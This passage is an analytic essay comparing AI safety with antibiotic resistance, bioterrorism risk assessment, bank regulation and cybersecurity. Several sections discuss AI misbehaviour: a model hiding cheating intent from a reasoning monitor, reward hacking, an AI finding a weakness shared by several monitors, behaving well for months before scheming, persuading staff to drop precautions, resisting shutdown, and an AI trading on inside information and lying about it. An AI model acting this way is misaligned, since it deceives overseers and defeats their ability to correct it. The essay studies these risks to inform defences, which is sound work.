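Countries can still reverse the trend for a particular bacterium. In 2006, *Klebsiella* resistant to carbapenems, drugs that doctors keep for serious infections, began spreading through Israeli hospitals. By March 2007 it had affected 1,275 patients in 27 hospitals, and local efforts had failed to stop it. The health ministry then required every hospital to report each case, keep carriers apart from other patients and assign them their own nurses. A national task force visited hospitals to check compliance and stepped in where it was lacking. New cases fell from 55.5 to 11.7 per 100,000 patient-days in about a year, and hospitals that followed the isolation rules more closely had more success.

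Staff stopped carrying the bacterium from bed to bed. It was as resistant as before, and no new drug was involved. This somewhat supports Narayanan and Kapoor's preference for controls outside the model, since a safeguard can work without changing the hazard itself.

Overall, though, the record looks more like slow decline than stable management. Doctors switch from one drug to the next as each stops working, and companies don't develop replacements quickly enough. Better hygiene and vaccines have so far prevented many additional deaths, and the decline is slow enough to leave time for more of both. An untreatable infection that kills one patient also leaves the hospital able to treat others, so people can keep learning from their failures.

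### AI training as selection

Developers train an AI model by repeatedly adjusting its weights to raise its score. This can produce behaviour that neither the developers nor the model intended. If a wrong answer that looks right scores as well as a correct one, training can favour answers that look right. Reward hacking, in which an AI agent scores well by exploiting a flaw in its task, can begin the same way.

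A safeguard can select for the failures it doesn't detect, much as an antibiotic kills susceptible bacteria and leaves resistant ones to spread. In 2025, OpenAI researchers used a second model to read an AI's written reasoning and penalised the AI when the reasoning showed an intention to cheat. The AI learned to leave the intention out of its reasoning and went on cheating.

Selection can produce behavior that looks planned. In *Optimization of lag time underlies antibiotic tolerance in evolved bacterial populations*, Fridman, Goldberg and colleagues (2014) gave *E. coli* an antibiotic for a fixed number of hours each day. Because the drug killed only growing cells, the bacteria evolved to stay dormant for about as long as each dose lasted and then start growing, though they had no knowledge of the schedule. Training might likewise produce an AI that behaves well in tests and badly afterwards,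 even if the AI has no plan to deceive.

In the experiment with the giant dish, gradual steps let the bacteria reach doses they could not have reached in one jump. Similarly, if developers patch each small failure by training against it, they might gradually lead their models towards failures that their tests can't detect. This is only an analogy, but it shows that a gradual approach doesn't always favour the people running the safeguards.

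Developers have an advantage over doctors because they control the selection. Bacteria keep evolving in every patient, whereas a model's weights change only when somebody trains it. A company can keep some monitors out of training, much as hospitals keep some antibiotics in reserve. But this protection weakens with use, because if the company discards each model that a reserved monitor catches and trains another until one passes, it is again selecting for models that the monitor misses.

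### When a system can model its safeguards

AI companies also rely on combinations of safeguards. If two monitors each miss one harmful action in 100, and their mistakes are independent, both will miss the same action one time in 10,000. But monitors built from similar models and trained on similar data probably miss many of the same actions. Researchers can measure how often bacteria resist both drugs in a combination and add a third. AI developers can do something similar as long as the failures are accidental.

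The comparison fails once a system understands that it is being monitored and can reason about how the monitors work, because it can then search for a weakness they share instead of finding one by chance. If it finds a kind of message that both monitors misclassify, it can use that kind every time, and the failure rate of one in 10,000 becomes irrelevant. Adding a third monitor helps only if the system can't find a way to evade all three, and past failure rates are little help in predicting whether it can.

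A planning system can also cross gaps that stop evolution. The bacteria could not reach the highest dose without a useful intermediate step, but a planner can accept a loss now for a gain later, for example by behaving well for months. Resistant bacteria can also be detected in blood samples because they grow whether or not anyone is testing them, whereas Harms warned that an AI might not scheme until it could succeed. And isolation worked in Israel partly because *Klebsiella* spreads on people's hands and can't persuade nurses to stop wearing gloves, while an AI might persuade people to drop their precautions.

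## The US bioterrorism risk assessment

A bioterrorist attack involves both a germ and a person who plans how to use it. In 2004 President George W. Bush ordered regular assessments of this threat, and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) finished the first in 2006. DHS took its method from reactor safety, and risk analysts argued for the next five years about whether the method could work for attackers, who choose their targets.

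### An event tree for terrorists

The assessment ranked 28 biological agents, including anthrax, by the number of deaths expected from each. The National Research Council's *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk* (2008) describes the assessment's 17-stage event tree, which starts with how often a terrorist group tries to attack. Later stages cover the type of target, how the group obtains and spreads the agent, and the points at which the authorities might stop it. Experts assigned probabilities to the branches, including a terrorist's choice between a large building and the food supply, just as they would to a generator failing to start in a reactor assessment. In a briefing that DHS later released, the contractor Battelle called the step from reactor accidents to bioterrorism generally straightforward.

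DHS asked the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, to review the assessment. The review committee found many ordinary faults, including mathematical errors and a model of disease spread that needed data nobody had. DHS had also scaled the results so that the risks of all the agents added up to 1, without giving the scale. Readers could see that one agent was riskier than another, but not whether to expect ten deaths from an agent or a million.

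Fixing these problems would not have resolved the committee's main objection, which was that the assessment treated terrorists' decisions as random events. The probability that they would choose an attack did not depend on how much harm it would do. The National Research Council concluded that this probability "should be an output of analysis, not an input". It advised the government not to base decisions on the assessment until DHS had corrected it.

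Treating terrorist attacks as random events leaves out the attackers' choices, as the 1988 bombing of Pan Am Flight 103 shows. According to the National Research Council's *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*, terrorists checked in a bag containing a bomb in Malta, where security was minimal. The bag changed planes in Frankfurt and London, where staff assumed somebody had already inspected it. The bombers could pick a route on which all three airports' defences would fail together.

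### The case for keeping probabilities

Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010), in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*, defended the method. They used a common formula for terrorism risk:

risk = probability of attack × probability that the attack succeeds × consequences

In their view, a probability of attack, like any probability, summarises what analysts believe on the evidence they have. Officials have to judge how likely an attack is anyway, and words are easy to misread. In 1951 an American intelligence estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". The State Department took this to mean fairly low odds. Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible for the estimate, had meant odds of 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. When he asked the others who had agreed to the wording, they gave probabilities ranging from 20 to 80%.

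Ezell and colleagues accepted that terrorists adapt. They proposed assessing probabilities under current defences and reassessing them whenever the defences change. They saw no fundamental difference between this and estimating the risk from a natural or engineered system. But they admitted that it is nearly impossible to tell whether terrorists have noticed a new defence and changed their plans. This weakens the proposal considerably, because the reassessment depends on that information.

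DHS could also cite a poll of seven leading risk experts. Five agreed that event trees are useful for assessing terrorism risk, and the other two wanted to add methods while keeping probabilities. However, the poll asked about event trees in general, and the experts may not have known the 2006 assessment.

### How a risk estimate can mislead

Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, used a series of invented examples to dispute the claim that there is no fundamental difference. In one, experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood, and the attacker learns the ranking. He avoids the top two because the defenders may be ready for them, and the bottom two because they would probably fail, so he chooses the third. The attack ranked most likely then has no chance of happening, and reordering the list doesn't change this because he switches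 to whichever attack is now third.

Another attacker might have no idea which plan would work and try whichever one the experts rank first. The ranking would then predict the attacker's choice correctly, even if the experts had ordered the plans at random.

The defender could prevent both problems by keeping the ranking secret. But past data can mislead the defender even if nothing leaks, as in this example of two kinds of attack.

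| Successful attacks | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Elite attackers | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary attackers | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All attackers | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Both groups of attackers succeed more often with type B. Type A's overall success rate is four times as high only because the elite attackers mostly used it, a reversal that statisticians call Simpson's paradox. A defender who has only the overall rates in the bottom row will spend the budget on stopping type A. If the new defences push attackers towards type B, each group's success rate roughly doubles.

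Success rates also depend on how patient attackers are. An attacker who waits for a 90% chance of success will attack less often than one who strikes at 50%, but a larger share of his attacks will succeed against the same defences. A decade without attacks could therefore mean that the defences are good or that an attacker is waiting for better odds.

### Plan A or plan B

In Brown and Cox's main example, the attacker has the resources for only one of two plans. Both sides know that plan A has a 30% chance of working and plan B 60%. Either would kill a million people if it worked against an undefended target. The defender can protect heavily against one plan, which cuts that plan's death toll to 100,000, or lightly against both, which cuts the toll of either to 200,000. The attacker wants only to succeed, whatever the death toll, so these defences do not affect his choice.

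A conventional analysis predicts that he will choose B, because 60% is more than 30%. If he does, defending heavily against B saves an expected 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 lives, while splitting the defence saves 0.6 × 800,000 = 480,000. The best choice under this analysis is therefore to put the whole defence against B.

Now suppose the attacker can find out beforehand whether B will work. In 60% of cases he learns that it will, and he uses it. In the other 40% he turns to A, which works 30% of the time, so the chance that he succeeds with A is 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12.

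| Defence | Expected lives saved from plan B | Expected lives saved from plan A | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy against B | 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 | 0 | 540,000 |
| Light against both | 0.6 × 800,000 = 480,000 | 0.12 × 800,000 = 96,000 | 576,000 |

Splitting the defence now saves 36,000 more lives. The conventional analysis did not show this because it assigned zero probability to the attacker using plan A.

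Better-calibrated experts would not have corrected the mistake. Experts are well calibrated if the things they call 60% likely happen about 60% of the time, and the experts in this example are already perfectly calibrated, since plan B does have a 60% chance of working and plan A a 30% chance. The attacker learns something after the experts have given their estimates, and acts on it. To choose the right defence, the defender also needs to know what the attacker could find out before attacking.

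Ezell objected in a letter that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know. Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, answered that analysts cannot do this when the terrorists know more than the analysts do. But Brown and Cox agree that analysts can sometimes model what an attacker might learn, so the disagreement is narrower than its tone suggests. In their example, an analyst who knew that the attacker could test plan B would give plan A a 40% probability, and ordinary arithmetic would then lead to the right defence. The example therefore counts against estimates that leave out the attacker's research, not against using probability at all. However, analysts often don't know what research is possible.

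The letter also cited a US military programme for forecasting international crises, which aimed for 80% accuracy. Brown and Cox replied with an evaluation of that programme. Simple models based largely on what had happened in the previous period came close to the target, but a model based only on that would miss every new conflict. High average accuracy is therefore little evidence that a model can predict the first time an opponent does something different.

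### Defences that don't depend on a forecast

Brown and Cox recommend robust optimisation, in which the defender lists the sets of attack probabilities that fit what is known, works out the worst expected loss for each defence, and picks the defence whose worst loss is smallest. In the example with two plans, the attacker might learn nothing useful, might test B, or might test both and prefer A if both would work. In the last case he uses A with probability 0.3 and B with probability 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. The expected deaths are as follows.

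| Defence | Attacker learns nothing | Tests B | Tests both | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy against A | 600,000 | 612,000 | 450,000 | 612,000 |
| Heavy against B | 60,000 | 180,000 | 342,000 | 342,000 |
| Light against both | 120,000 | 144,000 | 144,000 | 144,000 |

Splitting the defence results in 60,000 extra deaths if the attacker learns nothing, but it avoids the much larger losses in the other two cases. The defender can choose it without deciding which case is most likely.

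By Brown and Cox's numbers, an attacker who tests both plans has a 72% chance of success, compared with 60% for an attacker who learns nothing. He stays at home 28% of the time, but the attacks he makes always work. These figures don't support their further suggestion that a well-informed attacker may be less of a threat because he calls off attacks that would fail.

In these examples, the attacker ignores how well the defender has protected each target. Brown, Carlyle and Wood's appendix to the committee's review, *Optimizing Department of Homeland Security Defense Investments*, models an attacker who responds to that protection. In their defender-attacker-defender model, the defender first buys protection on a scale too large to hide. The attacker sees it and chooses the most damaging attack. The defender then limits the damage with supplies from the first move, such as vaccines. In a small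 example with three possible attacks and a budget of 3, the defender can afford either of two options.

| Protection | Damage from attack 1 | Damage from attack 2 | Damage from attack 3 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Option 1 (cost 2) | 9 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| Option 2 (cost 3) | 6 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 |

Option 2 is the better choice because it limits the attacker to 6.5 units of damage. Option 1 would look better if experts thought attack 2 the most likely, because it cuts the damage from that attack to 5. But an attacker who saw option 1 in place would switch to attack 1 and do 9 units of damage. Nobody has to estimate the probability of each attack beforehand, because the calculation produces it, as the committee wanted. The attacker's best reply to option 2 is to use attacks 2 and 3 half the time each.

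In the model, the attacker wants to do as much damage as possible and chooses perfectly. Real terrorists have other aims and make mistakes. The committee answered that an attacker with some other aim will do less of the damage the defender is trying to prevent, leaving the defender better off than the model predicts. That is true, but preparing for the worst can waste money on attacks that no real group would attempt. Ezell and colleagues complained that the committee's approach derives the probabilities from a model of the attacker instead of from intelligence about real groups.

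Rios and Rios Insua, in *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling*, try to use such intelligence without assuming that each side knows the other's aims and beliefs. The defender makes a range of guesses about the attacker's aims and beliefs, works out the attacker's best attack under each guess, and turns the results into probabilities. But the attacker is also guessing what the defender will do, so the defender has to estimate those guesses, then the attacker's guesses about the defender's guesses, and so on. When the defender has no more information to base an estimate on, the process ends with a neutral assumption.

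Large bioterrorist attacks are too rare to show which of these methods protects people best. The examples show only that some methods can fail badly against an opponent who plans.

### What a defender has to know about the opponent

The example of plans A and B shows that passive and strategic hazards differ in kind. But terrorists posed this problem long before advanced AI existed, and analysts changed their method in response. By 2008, military officers and staff at the Naval Postgraduate School, where Brown and his colleagues worked, had used models of this type in more than a hundred studies of infrastructure. Planning against its safeguards would therefore not by itself make an AI system unmanageable.

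The newer methods require the defender to have a rough idea of the opponent's aims, options and limits, which is usually possible with terrorists. The committee drew on a captured al-Qaeda training manual to identify terrorists' aims. It also recommended red teaming, in which people play the attackers and look for plans the defenders have missed. Terrorists have limited resources, so they cannot develop every pathogen.

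Not knowing an AI system's aims may be the smallest difficulty. A worst-case model still holds if the opponent wants something other than maximum damage, provided the defender has counted every kind of harm that matters.

A more serious problem is that the list of possible attacks may be incomplete. The limit of 6.5 units of damage in the small example holds only if the three listed attacks are the only ones possible. An AI that understood biology or computer security better than the defenders might find a fourth, and comparing defences against the first three would not reveal it. A human red team that understood less than the AI could miss it too. Gradual progress helps because defenders could use models they already trust to look for attacks that a slightly more capable model might attempt. This becomes less reliable as the gap between the two models grows, and it fails if the trusted model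 is misaligned.

Developers know much more about an AI system's limits than officials know about a terrorist's. They decide how much computing power it gets and which networks it can reach, and they can run the same model through thousands of staged situations. But those tests can miss deception, and a system that could try out its plans before acting would have the same advantage as the attacker who tests plan B. Secrecy may also be harder to keep, because developers publish descriptions of their tests and monitors, and later models may learn from those descriptions in training. The July 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face provides some evidence on whether AI agents already act strategically.

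If defenders cannot put any limit on what a system might do, the worst case is equally bad under every defence, so the calculation no longer helps them choose one. They would have to limit the system itself, by keeping it away from the tools and networks it would need or by not building it. Unlike counterterrorism officials, AI developers can still decide how capable the threat will be, if they are willing to hold back a system that competitors might build anyway.

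## Bank regulation and financial crises

Bankers study the rules that restrain them, as terrorists study defences, although most bankers only want to make money legally. Bank supervisors therefore have long experience with a strategic hazard, in which people adapt to the safeguards. In 2008 several of those safeguards failed at once, but governments kept the financial system running.

### How regulators keep banks standing

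A bank borrows money that depositors can withdraw at any time and lends it for years to people buying houses or running businesses. Its borrowers may fail to repay, or its depositors may all want their money back in the same week.

Capital is the shareholders' money in a bank, and it protects the bank against bad loans because shareholders take losses before anyone else. A bank with $100 of loans and $95 of deposits has $5 of capital, so it can lose $5 before its depositors are in danger. In 1988 the Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors, set the minimum at 8% of risk-weighted assets. Regulators weighted each asset by how risky they thought it was. Ordinary business loans counted in full, mortgages at 50%, and loans to rich countries' governments at zero, so a bank needed $4 of capital for $100 of mortgages. Supervisors now also run stress tests, in which they calculate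 how much capital each bank would have left after an imagined recession.

Capital doesn't necessarily stop a panic. A depositor who expects others to withdraw has good reason to withdraw first, so a rumour can ruin a sound bank. Deposit insurance removes that reason for most people. In the United States it covers up to $250,000 per customer at each bank. The central bank also acts as lender of last resort, lending to banks that own good assets but can't sell them fast enough. It creates its own currency, so it can't run out. These protections make banks more willing to take risks with other people's money, which is one reason regulators also require capital.

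### A measure that traders can game

Large banks track the risk of their trading with value at risk (VaR), the loss that a portfolio should not exceed at some level of confidence. A bank with a one-day 99% VaR of $50 million can expect to lose more than that on about one trading day in a hundred. Since the 1990s, regulators have let banks use their own VaR models to calculate how much capital they must hold against trading losses.

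A 99% VaR does not measure how large losses could be in the worst 1% of cases. Suppose a trader sells insurance against an event that has a 0.9% chance of happening and would cost the bank $100 million. A loss is less than 1% likely, so the 99% VaR is zero, and it would still be zero if the possible loss were $100 billion. AI researchers would call this reward hacking, because the trader collects the premium, and probably a bonus, in almost every year, while a capital rule based on VaR requires no capital against the position.

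If the bank takes on a second, independent position of the same kind, the chance of at least one loss is 1 − 0.991², or 1.79%. That is above 1%, so VaR rises from zero to $100 million. Two trading desks that each hold one of these positions can therefore both report a VaR of zero, even though a single desk holding both would report $100 million.

| Holding | Chance of any loss | 99% VaR | Average loss in the worst 1% of cases |
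|---|---|---|---|
| One position | 0.9% | 0 | $90 million |
| Two independent positions | 1.79% | $100 million | about $101 million |

The last column shows expected shortfall, which the Basel Committee has since chosen to replace VaR in its trading rules. This fixes the problem in this example, but somebody still has to supply the figure of 0.9%. In *The myth of the riskometer*, Danielsson (2009) calculated a VaR for IBM shares, which he thought might be the easiest exercise in risk modelling. The answer was accurate only to within about 30%, depending on the model and its assumptions. A bank that can choose among respectable models therefore has a lot of room to influence the result.

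### Danger from inside the system

Jon Danielsson and Hyun Song Shin, economists at the London School of Economics, thought better statistics would not fix the main weakness of such measures. In *Endogenous Risk* (2002), they argued that the worst financial damage comes from shocks that people inside the system create and amplify by reacting to one another, which they called endogenous risk.

Their main illustration is the Millennium Bridge in London, which swayed violently when it opened in June 2000. Each walker pushes slightly sideways with every step. The engineers seem to have assumed that the pushes of thousands of people walking at random would cancel out. But when the bridge moved, everybody shifted their weight at the same moment to keep their balance, which moved it further. In later tests, the sway grew only slightly with up to 156 people on the bridge, but much faster with ten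 more. A crowd seemed to have a negligible chance of falling into step, but on a gusty day with enough people on the bridge, it was almost certain to do so.

Bank rules can have the same effect. Suppose a bank has $100 of assets and $5 of capital, and must keep its capital at 5% of its assets. If prices fall by 1%, it has $99 of assets and $4 of capital. Since $4 is 5% of $80, the bank has to sell $19 of assets, almost a fifth of what it owns. One bank can do this without trouble, but if all banks do it together, prices fall again and they have to sell more.

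Danielsson and Shin found this pattern in the stock market crash of October 1987. Many funds were using portfolio insurance, a trading rule that limits losses by selling shares as they fall. Funds formally managed about $100 billion under such rules, only about 3% of the market's value. The market fell by about 10% over three days, which should have triggered $12 billion of sales, but the funds had sold only about $4 billion by the weekend. On Monday they still had the rest to sell, and American shares fell by more than 20% that day.

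Most risk models treat the market like roulette, where the bets don't affect the outcome. Danielsson and Shin compare it to poker, where the outcome depends on how the players act. Acting on an estimate of a reactor's core damage frequency changes that frequency only when operators use the estimate to improve the plant. But when every bank acts on value at risk (VaR) in the same way, the banks change the risk that VaR is supposed to measure. Regulators have sometimes recognised this. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, British regulators suspended a solvency test for life insurers for several weeks, because insurers trying to pass it would have had to sell shares into a falling market.

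The authors accept that the roulette view does little harm in calm markets, when traders hold different opinions and positions. But a safety measure that works only then is of limited use. When regulators drew up Basel II, a revised agreement that tied capital more closely to measured risk, Danielsson (2003) warned that it might make the whole banking system less stable.

### The failures of 2008

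In the early 2000s, American lenders gave mortgages to many people with poor credit. Banks pooled the mortgages and sold claims on the pools. Holders of the safer claims would be paid first, and holders of the riskier ones would take the first losses. Rating agencies gave most of the safer claims their highest grade, AAA. The banks paid for these ratings and could take their business to another agency. The agencies' models also gave little weight to the possibility of a nationwide fall in house prices, which had not happened since the Great Depression.

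Risk weights depended on these ratings. Under American rules from 2001, banks could count a AAA mortgage security at 20% of its value when calculating required capital. A bank needed $4 of capital to hold $100 of mortgages, but only $1.60 to hold $100 of AAA securities made from them, though the borrowers and houses were the same. VaR was also low because the models used prices from recent years, which had been calm.

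The Swiss bank UBS lost almost $19 billion on American mortgages in 2007. Its traders had insured many AAA positions against the first few per cent of losses. Past prices suggested this would be enough, and the insured positions added almost nothing to the bank's value at risk (VaR). Ratings, risk weights and VaR were supposed to be separate checks, but they failed together because all three relied on the same good years in the housing market.

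House prices fell, and banks and funds began selling what they could. In August 2007 several funds with similar computer-driven strategies sold at the same time, and the finance chief of Goldman Sachs said that prices had moved by 25 standard deviations several days in a row. On the usual bell curve, a move that large shouldn't happen even once in the lifetime of the universe. It is much less surprising if the funds' own selling was moving prices. Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand describe the same loop throughout the 2007–9 crisis in *Modelling financial turmoil through endogenous risk*. As prices fell, measured risk rose, so firms cut their holdings further.

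The investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, and banks almost stopped lending to one another. American employers cut nearly nine million jobs, and the recession spread to most rich countries. Such a crisis costs trillions of dollars in lost output.

### The reforms and the runs of 2023

Governments responded with Basel III, which raised the minimum for the best kind of capital from 2% of risk-weighted assets to 4.5%, plus a 2.5% buffer, and more for the largest banks. Because banks had found risk weights easy to game, it added a leverage ratio, which requires capital of at least 3% of total assets, however safe they look. Large banks also had to hold enough cash and easily sold assets to survive a month of withdrawals. New laws let governments close a failing bank in an orderly way and impose losses on its bondholders. The G20, a group of large economies, set up the Financial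 Stability Board (FSB) to watch for risks that cross borders.

Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023 despite this. It had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds backed by the American government. These carried little or no risk weight, because the government would almost certainly repay, but their market value fell when interest rates rose. On 8 March the bank announced a $1.8 billion loss on bonds it had sold. More than 90% of its deposits were above the insurance limit, and the next day customers withdrew $42 billion. By comparison, Washington Mutual lost about $17 billion in ten days before it failed in 2008. Regulators closed Silicon Valley Bank on 10 March, with about $100 billion of further withdrawals expected that day. Congress and the Federal Reserve had exempted banks of its size from some of the strictest rules a few years earlier.

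The government then protected all depositors, including uninsured ones, and charged the cost to other banks. The Federal Reserve offered loans against bonds at face value, ignoring their fall in price. Credit Suisse lost its customers' confidence the same month, even though it met its capital requirements. The Swiss authorities arranged its takeover by UBS over a weekend and wrote off about 16 billion francs of Credit Suisse bonds.

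The reforms didn't prevent runs, and the authorities went beyond their plans to stop them, but there was no repeat of 2008. In its November *Financial Stability Report* (2026), the Bank of England judges the UK financial system resilient despite volatile markets and government bond yields near two-decade highs in several countries. The Bank is keeping its 13% capital benchmark for major banks but plans to lower some capital floors, according to Financial News' *Bank of England's FPC plans lower bank capital floors* (2026). There may be good reasons to lower them, but lighter rules can look sensible until there is a run, as they did before Silicon Valley Bank failed.

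### What made the crisis survivable

Most of the losses in 2008 were on financial claims. When a borrower defaulted, the house was still there, and the dispute was over who would bear the loss. Governments could therefore move losses from one group to another. The British government put £45.5 billion into Royal Bank of Scotland and had recovered about £35 billion when it sold its last shares in 2025, so taxpayers paid the difference. The rescue did little for people who had lost their homes or years of work, but it kept cash machines and payrolls running.

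The people who ran the banks were also subject to law. Few senior bankers went to prison, but regulators could inspect the banks' accounts, replace the managers and sell the firms. When Lehman Brothers went bankrupt, its managers did not try to stop the court-appointed administrators from taking over.

Central banks also provided a backstop from outside the banking system, because they could create as much of their own currency as frightened banks wanted to borrow. Iceland's backstop was too small. Its three main banks had grown to around ten times the size of its economy, and they owed much of their debt in currencies that its central bank could not create. The government let the banks fail and protected domestic deposits, and the country recovered because it could borrow from the International Monetary Fund and other countries.

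Loss of control over AI has no backstop comparable to a central bank, which can end a panic because it can supply unlimited money. In a loss of control, people would lack the ability to correct the systems, and no institution holds that ability in reserve. An insurance fund could pay for the damage but could not restore control. Switching the system off would do little once copies were running abroad, and could cause serious harm if essential services depended on it. An AI might also resist, whereas even a badly run bank has managers who will obey a court.

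The lack of an outside rescuer is a better candidate for a difference in kind than the gaming of rules, which regulators have seen for decades. Bank regulators can tolerate mistakes because somebody outside can step in afterwards. Larger safety margins may make failure less likely, but they can't replace a rescue. The argument is weaker for limited failures. If one company or country lost control of its systems, the rest of the world might help it, as other countries helped Iceland, and gradual progress makes it more likely that limited failures will come first. Governments could also keep enough staff and equipment in reserve to run essential services without AI, but they don't seem close to doing so. *AI-driven cyber risk is top concern for global financial stability, watchdog says* (Reuters, August 2026) reported a warning from Andrew Bailey, chair of the FSB and governor of the Bank of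 England, that G20 countries lack systems even for managing the deployment of advanced models.

### AI inside the banks

Finance is a good test of whether an experienced regulatory regime can absorb AI in its own sector. Danielsson (2026) argues in the lecture slides *Artificial Intelligence*, updated in August, that AI mostly amplifies weaknesses that finance already had. Speed is one of them. Banks pursue profit on perhaps 999 days out of 1,000. On the other day they try to survive, and each bank has to decide whether to hold its investments or sell before everyone else does. When the investment firm Archegos collapsed in 2021, Goldman Sachs sold early and lost little, while Credit Suisse was slow and lost $5.5 billion.

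When rivals can sell faster, a bank has reason to sell at a lower risk of crisis. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a bank loses 1 if it sells and no crisis comes, 20 if it stays through a crisis, and nothing otherwise. If p is the probability of a crisis, the expected loss is 1 − p from selling and 20p from staying, so the bank should sell when p is above 1/21, or about 5%. If AI lets rivals sell within seconds, and staying through a crisis therefore loses the bank 100, the threshold falls to about 1%. The other banks make the same calculation, and their sales can themselves cause a crisis.

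*Artificial intelligence and financial crises* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2024) reaches a similar result with a game-theoretic model in which AI makes crises faster and more severe. In the slides, Danielsson expects crises to unfold in minutes or hours rather than days or weeks, which is too fast for officials who have to call a meeting first. The paper suggests that central banks set up lending facilities that switch on automatically. In the example, if a bank could rely on such loans to reduce the cost of staying to 4, it would sell only when a crisis was at least 20% likely. AI that predicted timely help might therefore hold its investments and calm the market.

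He also expects most banks to use the same few AI models, which will detect the same dangers at the same time and miss the same ones. Supervisors who buy those models will miss them too. If every bank then reports that all is well, their agreement will look like evidence that it is. The rules are also easy to exploit because they are public and change slowly. Without breaking the law, an AI could find forms of borrowing that the rules don't count as borrowing, or get a portfolio through a stress test without making it safer.

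Danielsson adds that "carrots and sticks do not work on AI", because AI does not fear prison or losing a bonus. He cites an experiment in which an AI told to obey securities law and maximise profits traded on inside information and then lied about it. His claim is too strong if it means that penalties no longer matter, because a fine still hurts the bank that chose the AI, and developers can train a model to behave differently. But a bank can respond to a penalty only by controlling its AI. Supervisors now depend on the bank's ability to do that, and it may not know how.

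Central banks have started to take these problems seriously. In her speech *Agents of change* (2026), Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, admitted that AI progress had surprised the Bank in the spring. According to Banking Exchange's *Bank of England Warns AI Agents Could Need New Rules*, she also said that existing rules "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that a person could not realistically approve every action. The Bank is running simulations with the Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements to find out which designs make AI agents herd. It is also considering market-wide kill switches, according to Computer Weekly. These would extend the approach of circuit breakers, which American exchanges introduced in response to the 1987 crash to halt trading after a steep fall.

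The debt that pays for AI is even more familiar. The Bank of England expects the largest technology companies to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds this year, according to Dow Jones' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). Danielsson thinks that if the investments disappoint, the danger to the financial system will depend on how much of the debt banks hold and whether supervisors can see it. Supervisors have asked both questions about every lending boom since 2008.

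Bank supervisors have less power over AI that comes from outside the banks. In August the Financial Stability Board (2026) published a letter in which Bailey said the most immediate AI concern was the effect of the most advanced models on cyber risk. He asked financial firms to prepare to recover from attacks, and asked governments to support the safe release of models. In June the European Systemic Risk Board (2026), which watches over the EU's financial system, had warned of a possible permanent rise in systemic cyber risk, with "no fully effective mitigation framework available". A bank supervisor can order a bank to hold more capital or stop using a trading agent, but can't order an AI company to delay a model. Narayanan and Kapoor's plan to divide AI among existing regulators therefore works fairly well for AI that a bank uses, but not for AI that outsiders use to break into the bank.

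## Cybersecurity, and resilience versus prevention

Criminals and spies have been breaking into networked computers for about forty years, and nobody has found a way to stop them. Security teams fix flaws, attackers find new ones, and most companies treat the losses as a cost of doing business. Voters don't demand better, and the security expert Bruce Schneier notes in *What Will It Take?* that cybersecurity has never been an issue in American election campaigns. The attackers plan, as terrorists do, but they strike every day, so there is a long record of how well ordinary defences work against them.

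### Why the losses have stayed bearable

The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko thinks people have been right not to worry more about cybersecurity. Fabius Maximus' *Why hackers haven't destroyed America* (2019) reproduces much of Odlyzko's essay *Cybersecurity is not very important*. He observed that experts had warned for decades of a "digital Pearl Harbor", yet none had come, even though many organisations had not bothered with simple, available protections. Hurricanes, the Fukushima meltdowns and the 2008 financial crash had all done more damage than any attack on computers. Odlyzko concluded that muddling through with small patches had worked and would go on working.

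He does expect a digital Pearl Harbor eventually. In an interview with Communications of the ACM, he said that a solar storm or a programming mistake could do similar damage, and that restoring a network is much the same job whatever brought it down. He therefore recommends dull measures such as backups that attackers can't easily corrupt.

Measured losses fit his view better than the most quoted figures do. A popular projection put the cost of cybercrime at $10.5 trillion in 2025, nearly a tenth of world output. Americans reported $16.6 billion of losses from internet crime to the FBI in 2024, about 0.06% of national output, and much of that was fraud that required no hacking. Many victims never report a crime, but actual losses would have to be well over a hundred times larger than reported losses to reach a tenth of output. Sasha Romanosky, a researcher at RAND, estimated in 2016 that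 a typical incident cost an American company less than $200,000, or about 0.4% of its yearly revenue, which is a smaller share than shops lose to theft and mislaid stock.

One reason is that most attackers want money. Suppose, with invented numbers, that breaking into a company takes $20,000 worth of work and has a one in 20 chance of producing a $300,000 ransom. The expected takings are $15,000, so a gang would lose money on average by attacking. The company's defences can therefore be imperfect and still deter the gang. But this protection depends on the cost of the work. If AI reduced that to $2,000, the attack would become profitable, and the company would have to cut the gang's chance of success to less than one in 150 to make it unprofitable again.

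The profit motive also limits what criminals do once they are inside a system. Odlyzko points out that they nearly always want to take data or money without revealing who they are, and seldom want to destroy the system. Governments have the skill to do far more damage, but they have to consider retaliation.

The damage from a cyberattack is usually local, and a company with good backups can repair most of it, though it can't make stolen medical records secret again. When somebody finds a flaw in a widely used program, its maker can write one fix for every customer. Defenders can also use the attackers' tools, and they have the advantage of being allowed to look inside the systems they test.

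Odlyzko even sees some protection in badly organised software. Attackers who break into a tangled system rarely understand it completely, so they leave traces and make mistakes. The creators of Stuxnet, for example, let it escape from the Iranian nuclear site they had targeted. This protection may not last, because an AI system could probably make sense of tangled code that a human attacker would give up on.

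### NotPetya

The most expensive cyberattack so far began on 27 June 2017. Russian military intelligence had taken over the update system of M.E.Doc, an accounting program that most Ukrainian businesses used, and used it to send out malicious software called NotPetya. It copied itself from one Windows computer to the next without human help. One method used a flaw that the US National Security Agency had kept secret for spying until hackers leaked it. Another collected passwords from each infected computer and tried them on others.

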